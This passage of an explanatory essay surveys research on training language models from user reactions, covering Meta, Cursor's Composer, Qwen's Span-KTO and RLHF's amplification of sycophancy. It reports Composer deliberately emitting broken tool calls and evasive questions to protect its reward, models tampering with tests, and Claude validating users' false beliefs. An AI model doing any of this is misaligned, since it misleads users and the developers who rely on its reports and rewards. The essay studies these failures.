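A company can also take feedback from the user's next message, which might say that the answer was wrong or ask for it again with the dates fixed. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, had a language model classify 238,636 user replies in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. About 14% criticised the previous answer, 1.3% praised it and the rest did neither. Peng and colleagues got similar figures from a smaller sample. A model trained on written feedback, which is mostly complaint, could end up quite different from one trained on hearts, which record only approval.

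Praise also doesn't always mean that an answer was good. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, and some used praise to encourage it to break its safety rules. A developer that rewarded every praised answer would also reward compliance with these users.

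Liu and colleagues then trained two small models to produce more of what users praised and less of what they complained about. Mistral-7B improved on a set of short questions. Vicuna-7B barely changed on those questions, and its score on a harder set fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which conversations the researchers used. Training on answers rewritten to address the complaints helped mainly on the short questions.

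Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers measure success. They asked models to revise 1,000 answers from real conversations. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the user's complaint and in 89% with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. They then asked a language model to choose between the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the complaint had solved the problem. It chose that revision only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

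I find the direction of this result more convincing than its size.

Human checkers largely agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had worked for errors the researchers had planted, but agreed only weakly for real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how well a model revised its response when it was shown the complaint, but they didn't train a model on the complaints.

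Any developer using this data faces another limit. A language model that sorted the feedback judged that only 47.9% of it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone requests a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the complaint is useful for that person, but training on it would make the model give vegan recipes to everyone else.

Peng and colleagues had more success by heavily filtering ordinary conversations before turning them into a reward. They used a language model to sort WildChat feedback by level of satisfaction, discarded the unclear cases and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 examples. It matched or beat several conventional reward models on some tests, particularly those that reward factual accuracy over style, but trailed them on others. Using it to train a Llama model raised that model's average score across six benchmarks from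 58.1 to 62.6.

During filtering, Peng and colleagues also corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, from users who had complained about proper refusals. When tested on requests that should be refused, the reward model ranked the refusal higher in 90.4% of cases with this small correction, up from 28.5% without it. But the correction also made the model more likely to favor refusing harmless requests, where the share of cases in which it ranked the helpful answer higher fell from 97% to 72%.

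Liu and colleagues had found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before complaints than at other times. The two findings are compatible. Because refusals are rare, a reward model may learn about them mostly from a few hundred labels, so a small group of annoyed users can have a large effect on compliance. In this case, a language model classified refusals as proper or not, and its classifications replaced the users' judgements.

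Customers' politeness can also mislead a model. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained very small models every night on the day's tasks that users seemed happy with. In a customer-service simulation where customers couldn't see whether the task had been done, 80% of the training examples were failed tasks for which the customer had thanked the model. Because the customers were simulated, we can't infer much about real ones from this figure. But real customers also thank an assistant for a refund that never arrives, and even a perfect reading of their reactions wouldn't reveal the failure.

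### Using reactions more cautiously

Another Meta team decided against using reactions directly as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would reply within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictions were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

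They found the same bias towards endings as in the heart study, with thumbs up concentrated on flattering farewells. Users also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the final answer, so the reward model learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, that a reward model could predict reactions by recognising the activity without judging the response. A user's mood earlier in the conversation also affected the score of the latest reply.

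The team's main reward came instead from trained annotators, who compared responses for how engaging they were. This reward also failed when the team optimized for it too hard. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team then treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

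Users' reactions kept a smaller role. The team had models write several responses to real prompts, ranked them partly by the predicted chance of a thumbs up or a reply, and used the best ones as examples for the next version to imitate. Users also influenced the model through their conversations with it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the reward model's input so that emojis couldn't be rewarded. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis in a response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the model was copying the style of the earlier messages in its prompts.

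## Learning from professional users of coding agents

Programmers reveal more about whether an answer was useful than people talking to a companion chatbot do. They keep the code, change it or delete it, and if it doesn't run, they usually come back and complain. Much of their work is also paid. Coding agents, which read and edit a project's files and run commands to finish a task, are therefore the clearest public example of customers' work changing a model's weights.

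Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described how it learns from professional users. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in December, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026).

### A new version every five hours

Cursor offers its customers a choice of models, including its own, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train Composer on its customers' reactions. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its autocomplete feature.

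The editor records how people respond to Composer's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust Composer's weights, then tests the new version to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to customers. One round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

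Speed matters because users' reactions to an old version of the model don't necessarily apply to the current one. If Cursor trained on last month's reactions, it would be more likely to strengthen a behavior that was already strong enough.

Coding models still train mainly in simulated projects. These can reproduce a programmer's computer quite closely, but the programmer's behavior is much harder to simulate. Federico Cassano, who worked on Composer, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell when it is running in a fake environment. Training on sessions with real users avoids both problems.

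The tests that each version of Composer must pass also come from real work, but not from customers' work. One of them, CursorBench, uses tasks from Cursor engineers' own sessions, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The typical task description is only 390 characters long, so the model has to infer what the engineer meant. Cursor scores code quality and the agent's behaviour during the session as well as whether the code works. Customers' reactions may influence how Composer changes, but Cursor's engineers decide which changes count as making it worse.

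Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5 among customers using Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, and don't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If 80% of edits had survived before, the new figure would be 81.8% if the change is relative and 82.3% if it is in percentage points. Shorter waits may also explain part of the fall in dissatisfied messages, so that fall doesn't necessarily mean the code improved.

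### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned at least two ways to protect its reward without doing better work.

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, a short structured instruction that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer therefore got a negative reward when it tried a hard task and failed, but not when it wrote an invalid call instead. It learned to write invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

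Probably no customer wants an agent that sabotages its own commands. The habit came from a data-cleaning rule that removed some of the customers' worst experiences before training. Training on customers' sessions can therefore give a model a disposition that none of those customers rewarded.

In the other hack, which looked more like good behavior, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse option. Without a fix, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

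A customer can't easily tell a useful question from an evasive one. If Composer asks which database to use, it may need the answer, or training may have taught it that asking is safer than editing. Cursor could detect the problem only by looking at the rate of editing across many sessions. Its measure of surviving edits might even have improved, since an agent that avoids difficult edits probably makes fewer that users discard.

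At Meta, training on hearts had the opposite effect, roughly halving the number of follow-up questions. So customer feedback doesn't consistently make models ask more or fewer questions, and the effect depends a lot on how the company converts the feedback into a reward. Both of Composer's habits are ways of avoiding blame rather than sycophancy, and a model can learn them from customers without flattering them.

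### Complaints from a company's own engineers

In June 2026, the team behind Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, published a more detailed study, *The Verification Horizon*. The team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior software engineers at Alibaba worked with a coding assistant. Half the sessions ended within three rounds, each consisting of one message from the engineer and everything the assistant did in response.

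The engineers rarely praised the assistant. Excluding each session's opening request, 76.6% of their messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. When the assistant got something right, they usually moved on to the next job. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about faulty execution, such as code that crashed, and 21.1% were about misunderstanding the request. Only 2.1% were about how the assistant communicated. These engineers cared much more about whether the work was right than about the assistant's tone. This is some reason to expect a model trained on their feedback to flatter users less than one trained on heart reactions.

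A language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, classified the messages. For each one, the judge recorded separately what the engineer felt and whether that feeling was fair. If an engineer calls it ridiculous that the assistant can't read a file another program has locked, the judge should record a negative, unreasonable reaction, since the lock wasn't the assistant's fault. If an engineer glances at a function with an obvious bug and writes that it looks fine, the reaction is positive but unreasonable, and under Qwen's instructions, it can't be used as a good example. Qwen wrote both illustrations for the judge.

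Separating the two judgements is useful because a classifier that recorded only one verdict might substitute its own assessment for the engineer's opinion, or treat every opinion as correct. The judge also had to cite the engineer's words as evidence and choose neutral in unclear cases.

The judge found 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations reasonable and considered only about 0.8% of the complaints unfair. These figures may overstate how sound the engineers' evaluations were. Before classification, Qwen removed the assistant's reasoning and most of its tool output, so the judge read a summary of what the assistant had done. The judge could spot an unfair insult more easily than a subtle bug the engineer had missed.

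### How Span-KTO uses the reactions

Qwen trained the coding model directly on the labelled sessions, using a method called Span-KTO. KTO learns from individual responses labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs to compare. A span is the assistant's work in response to one request. Qwen decided against training a reward model on this data because it expected a stronger coding model to exploit the gap between the reactions the reward model predicted and what engineers wanted.

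For each span that drew praise or a complaint, Qwen calculates how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began:

r = sum over the span's tokens of [log(p) − log(p₀)]

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to a token, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. Qwen then subtracts z, a running average of r across spans. Leaving out two constants that set the weight of praise and complaints, the loss is

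−σ(β × (r − z)) if the engineer approved

−σ(−β × (r − z)) if the engineer complained

The function σ squeezes any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Training lowers the loss, so spans that engineers liked become more likely than average and spans they disliked become less likely. With β at 0.01, the value that worked best, a disliked span 50 points above the average has a loss of −0.38. Moving it to 50 points below the average lowers the loss to −0.62. The curve flattens at both ends, so once a span is far from the average, pushing it further changes the loss little.

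For neutral spans, the model simply learns to imitate what the assistant did.

Qwen compared a model trained with Span-KTO to one trained to imitate the same sessions without using the engineers' reactions. The Span-KTO model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, compared with 54.2% for the imitation model. On Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8%. Because both models learned from the same sessions, this is good evidence that the reactions were valuable. The larger gain on Aone-bench may come partly from learning how the company's engineers like to work.

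A simpler method, which gave liked work a weight of 1.2 and disliked work a weight of 0.8, gained only one point on SWE-bench Verified. Ignoring the disliked work was worse than imitating it, lowering the average on three public tests from 41.8% to 37.2%. Even the disliked work seems to contain a lot of competent programming.

### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it is harder for the model to get away with it. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a programmer with a job to finish will soon notice that the code doesn't work. Every attempted hack therefore shows the developers a problem they can fix.

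Jackson and colleagues' argument has some merit, because a programmer knows things about the job that nobody wrote into a test and can object to faults the test's designer didn't think of. But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as they say themselves. Both of Composer's hacks exploited cases where it didn't. The broken tool calls could have greatly annoyed customers without affecting the reward, because Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor found the needless questions through its monitoring.

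Developers can also monitor simulated training. Qwen's models sometimes passed software tests by finding the published solution or tampering with the tests. After Qwen filtered out badly designed tasks and began monitoring how the model reached its answers, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, Cursor noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to correct such behaviours when needed. Real users add an independent check, but developers seem to have done most of the work of catching these hacks.

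Users are a much weaker check on faults they can't see. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a bug first causes trouble three weeks later, Cursor could have released about 100 newer versions by then, and the original edit will probably have counted as a success.

Qwen's method has a similar gap. If an engineer says nothing about a piece of work, the judge must record a neutral reaction, even if it detects a serious problem. Span-KTO then trains the model to imitate that work, including any bugs that nobody noticed. About three-quarters of the messages after the opening request are neutral.

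In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) rely on users even more heavily. They trained a code-completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud eventually left in their files, whether or not it matched the model's first suggestion. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues call the developers' final code "irrefutable ground truth" because developers are responsible for their work and correct what is wrong. That is often reasonable, but responsible developers still ship bugs. A second language model trims the code to a suitable length but is told not to change its logic, so a mistake that the developer missed would usually remain.

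A coding agent can mislead users about its own work. If it reports that all the tests pass when it hasn't run them, a busy programmer may thank it and move on. Training on that reaction would reward the false report.

Qwen's results give some evidence against this worry. Its team had a language model rate the coding models' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified. One category, unreliable delivery, included false claims to have checked the work. On tasks the model failed to solve, its score in this category was 13.9% better after Span-KTO than after plain imitation. The category also covers other faults, such as ignoring error messages, so the improvement in honesty could be smaller or larger than that. Still, if the engineers had mostly rewarded confident reports of success, the score would probably have got worse.

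The engineers in that study were senior professionals who could read the code. Someone who builds an app by describing it to an agent and judges it by whether the buttons work would probably catch fewer of these faults. Companies that train on feedback from both kinds of user may get a less reliable signal than Qwen did.

### Obedience and pushback

Neither Cursor's account nor Qwen's study reports whether training on users' reactions made a model less willing to object to a bad instruction. Cursor's figures can't show whether it did, because users would send fewer dissatisfied messages if the model made fewer mistakes, but also if it stopped raising unwelcome objections. Qwen rated its models on six kinds of fault, including misunderstanding the user and doing more than the user asked, but failing to object when the user is wrong was not one of them.

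OctoBench provides some evidence on ordinary obedience by testing whether a coding agent follows the instructions that come with the software it runs in. Qwen's model scored 62.3% after plain imitation and 67.4% after Span-KTO. The simpler weighting method did almost as well, at 67.0%. Most customers would welcome this kind of compliance, and an agent that complies in this way can still push back.

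Engineers in Qwen's data complained about both too much initiative and too little. About 6.3% of complaints were that the assistant went beyond its instructions, for example by changing colours without being asked. Another 4.9% were about inefficiency, which includes stopping too often to wait for the engineer. In several of Qwen's examples of approval, an engineer tells the assistant to go ahead with a plan it proposed. Training on these reactions could teach a model to consult its user before a big change, which is deferential but also quite safe.

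Training is most likely to discourage the assistant from pushing back when the assistant is right and the engineer dismisses its advice. The judge should mark the dismissal as an unfair complaint, and Qwen notes that developers can give such complaints less weight or remove them. But the Span-KTO formula uses only the engineer's reaction, so if nobody filters out unfair complaints, training will make the assistant less likely to give correct advice in future.

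The unfair complaints are rare, at roughly 650 out of 82,000 if the 0.8% estimate is right, but they may still be enough to matter. Peng and colleagues corrected a similarly small number of labels, and their reward model became far more likely to prefer proper refusals. A company could test for the problem by giving its model the same bad instructions before and after this training and counting how often each version objects. One such instruction could be to delete a failing test so that the software appears to work.

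The test would need to isolate the effect of customers' reactions, because Cursor also shapes Composer's manner directly. It trained Composer 2 with separate rewards for coding style and communication. For Composer 2.5, it inserted written hints at points where the model had gone wrong, then trained the model to respond more as it would with the hints, even when they were absent. These methods could make Composer more agreeable even if customers' reactions had no effect.

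Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. This would make real-time RL similar to fine-tuning for a single customer, with rewards coming from the people using that version. If a firm's engineers find warnings irritating, their Composer might learn to give fewer, because no other customers' preferences would balance theirs.

### From Cursor's customers to Grok

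Data from Cursor's customers has also gone into Grok, the family of models made by SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI. Grok 4.5, released on July 8, 2026 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), was a joint project with Cursor. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* describes training the model on trillions of tokens of data from real interactions between developers and agents. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports "supplemental training on anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve coding and agentic performance. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, two days before Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed the takeover.

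SpaceXAI doesn't say whether it used customers' reactions as rewards. It lists supplemental training as a separate stage before reinforcement learning, so the model may simply have learned to predict what happens in a Cursor session. In that case, it could pick up the agents' habits as well as the programmers'. Some of those agents may have run on other companies' models, since Cursor's customers can choose them. Constantin reports that OpenAI's December agreement to keep supplying Cursor includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the output of OpenAI's models.

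Customer confidentiality is a separate concern. According to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, engineers at Cursor discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceXAI launched a personal agent called Grok Bot in August, and staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training. The investigation alone doesn't show that any had.

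SpaceXAI publishes results from two tests relevant to Grok's values. The sycophancy test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user confidently gives a wrong one. This rose from 0.01% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6. The other test measures how often the model misreports its beliefs under pressure, which rose from 0.67% to 1.90%. We can learn little from either increase about the influence of Cursor's customers, because both models trained on Cursor data and Grok 4.6 differed from Grok 4.5 in many other ways. The sycophancy test also seems too easy to be informative about either model.

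To find out how the Cursor data affected Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without, and compare them. The answer would matter even to people who never write code, because Grok 4.6 is the default model in SpaceXAI's add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel, and the company plans to bring it to its consumer chatbot.

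## Whether users reward flattery, and how training magnifies it

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister can't test the answer the way a programmer can run code and see an error message, so they may approve of a bad answer simply because it takes their side. Training can turn even a slight user preference for flattery into a strong habit in the model.

### How a slight preference grows

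How much training magnifies a preference depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number called β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If training strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

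π_ref × exp(r / β)

Here π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives the answer, r is the answer's reward, and exp is the exponential function. A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so training favours high-reward answers more strongly.

Suppose a user holds a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct them. If raters prefer agreement 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward that is higher by log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. The effect of training then depends on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model agrees half the time, the trained model agrees 55% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 0.1, and 98% when β is 0.05. The raters have the same preferences in all three cases, and only how hard the developer trains differs.

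The damage from training also depends on how often the model gave the wrong answer beforehand, and it is greatest on questions where the model's answers already varied. A model that starts out wrong 1% of the time would reach 7% with β at 0.1 and 36% with β at 0.05. One that starts at 0.01% would reach only about 0.5%, even with β at 0.05.

Now suppose that a second reward, for accuracy, scores the correct answer 0.15 higher, and the developer multiplies the user signal by a weight w. The wrong answer's net advantage is then 0.20w − 0.15, which is zero when w is 0.75. With β at 0.05, a weight of 0.5 cuts the wrong answer's share from 50% to 27%, while a weight of 1 raises it to 73%.

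### What decides the direction

Real prompts have many possible answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general case. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their β is the inverse of the one above, so in their paper a larger β means harder training.) Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the model's rate of agreement by

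Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers and Z is the average of exp(r / β). Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement rises if the agreeing answers tend to be the ones with a high exp(r / β). When training is light, the change is close to Cov(A, r) / β, and only average rewards matter. In the two-answer example, the covariance between agreement and reward is 0.05, which correctly predicts the rise from 50% to 55% when β is 1.

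Harder training gives more influence to the highest-scoring answers. To illustrate one of Shapira and colleagues' examples with invented numbers, suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth correction, which is unusually tactful, scores 3. Agreeing answers score higher on average, 1 against 0.3. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, light training with β at 2 raises agreement to 55%. Harder training with β at 0.5 cuts it to 15%, because the model learns to give the tactful correction. Harder training can also increase agreement, if the highest-scoring answers are a few very charming pieces of flattery. A short trial run therefore doesn't reliably show whether a longer one will raise or lower agreement.

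The rewards come from raters' choices between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them. If those choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds of choosing agreement, which can be negative even when raters choose agreement more than half the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% grovel so badly that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09 because their strong dislike of the worst flattery outweighs their mild preference for the rest. Light training would therefore reduce agreement.

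Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on such ratings makes models more sycophantic than training on independent raters' judgements does. They didn't test this, but it matters a lot for deployment feedback, because users who press thumbs up are nearly always rating answers to their own questions.

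### How often reward models side with a mistaken user

Shapira and colleagues also measured the reward gap in practice. They took factual questions and added text in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or asked if the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections.

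They then tried best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising N has a similar effect to training harder but doesn't change the model's weights. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model tended to score it higher and fell on the others, as the formula predicts. A version of the model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts than the version from before that training.

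This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about commercial chatbots. The public reward models may not have learned from any product's users. The researchers also told the model which side to take when it wrote the 128 answers, and those answers may differ from the ones it would give without that instruction.

The mathematics also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.20 cancels the gap and keeps the wrong answer's share at 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model had before this training. It also requires software to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model trained against an imperfect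 detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as mentioning only the facts that suit the user. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), which found that a similar penalty worked with best-of-N.

### What Claude's users approve of

The most direct evidence from a commercial product comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that should reflect the user's own values. For example, Claude might confirm a worried user's self-diagnosis of a rare disease, or write a breakup message that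 the user sends word for word.

To find out how common this was, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's own summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their moral judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation. In some severe cases, it told people that their suspicions of being stalked or spied on were "CONFIRMED".

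Sharma and colleagues also examined a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true whether the risk concerned beliefs, moral judgements or actions, and across all topics.

The pattern changed when users seemed to have adopted Claude's moral judgement and acted on it, or sent a message it had written. These users were less likely than average to give a thumbs up. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret. Users who had come to believe something false and acted on it were still more likely than average to give a thumbs up. A company that rewards thumbs up would be rewarding some conversations that left people deluded, because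 those people hadn't noticed anything wrong.

These ratings can't show that users preferred a risky answer to a better one, because the users never saw the better one. People who confide in a chatbot may also rate it generously whatever it tells them. A rating covers the whole conversation, so a user might have liked the sympathy and ignored the advice. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the classifying, although it came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time in a validation test.

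The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase took several months, and a change caused only by a release should have appeared at once. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As models improve, users may also send fewer complaints about simple failures, which would make risky conversations a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common. Anthropic says that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next. The trend is therefore poor evidence that training on approval made Claude worse.

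### A reward model that was nearly neutral

Anthropic doesn't use raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as its only reward, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 conversations in which a user, for instance, asked Claude to confirm a claim or make a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers used best-of-N sampling to see which ones the reward model favoured.

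Selecting harder for reward did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers, so the covariance in the formula was close to zero. This is a better result than users' ratings suggested, perhaps because the reward for honesty offsets users' taste for validation. However, training against this reward model would also do little to stop a model that already gave disempowering answers from giving them. The prompts were artificial, and the language model that judged the answers sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference.

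### Trust in an agreeable model

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison missing from Claude's ratings. Its three experiments randomly assigned 2,405 people in the United States to agreeable or critical answers. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

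People rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and rated their likelihood of returning with a similar question 13% higher. These percentages are differences in average scores on seven-point scales. Those who discussed a real conflict with the agreeable chatbot were also 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends.

Participants often described the agreeable model as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many didn't recognise the flattery. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but the reply influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. A company can't assume that users will discount flattery once they know it comes from an AI.

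The critical model disapproved of what the participants had done. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. The experiments therefore show only that people prefer being told they were right to being told they were wrong, not that they prefer flattery to every kind of honest answer. A sympathetic reply that also explained the sister's side might have done well. Warmer wording alone probably wouldn't close the gap, since it made no significant difference to the quality ratings.

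Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They think optimising for user satisfaction has probably already pushed models in this direction. That is plausible, but they didn't train any models, and a high rate of endorsement could have other causes. They also asked participants whether they would return, but didn't observe whether they did. If participants do what they said, flattery would pass the retention test that Meta used to choose heart reactions.

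### Meta's evidence against a general taste for flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided much of the early support for blaming sycophancy on human feedback. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. This suggested a simple explanation, that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like agreement.

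*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study published in October, tested whether people prefer agreement as broadly as that explanation requires. A language model scored every answer from 0, a strong challenge to the user, to 6, an explicit endorsement. Because a model should agree with a user who is right, the language model also judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgments matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases.

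The data come from three collections of human choices between answers. Anthropic's HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers who picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from different models. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries and aims to capture diverse values. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

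| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
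| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and they are often largest where agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, people favoured agreement much more strongly when the user was right about a fact than when the user made an invalid moral claim. In Community Alignment, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to an invalid moral claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that inappropriate agreement was only slightly more common among preferred answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, with almost no difference in Community Alignment. They conclude that the simple explanation is too broad.

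That conclusion seems right, but even a small gap may do harm. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In the worked example, a 55% preference for agreement was enough to produce a model that wrongly agreed 98% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the answers in these datasets also differed in quality and other ways, and the preference does harm only where agreement is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims may favor agreement for good reasons and still teach the model that agreeing with users is rewarded.

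The figure of +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the most worrying, because this collection, with real users voting on an open site, is the most like deployment feedback. It fits the conjecture that people favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions. But across all kinds of claims, the gap is slightly larger for the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, which doesn't fit the conjecture. The size of the figure is also uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and at Chatbot Arena's usual rate of ties, a category with barely that many would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

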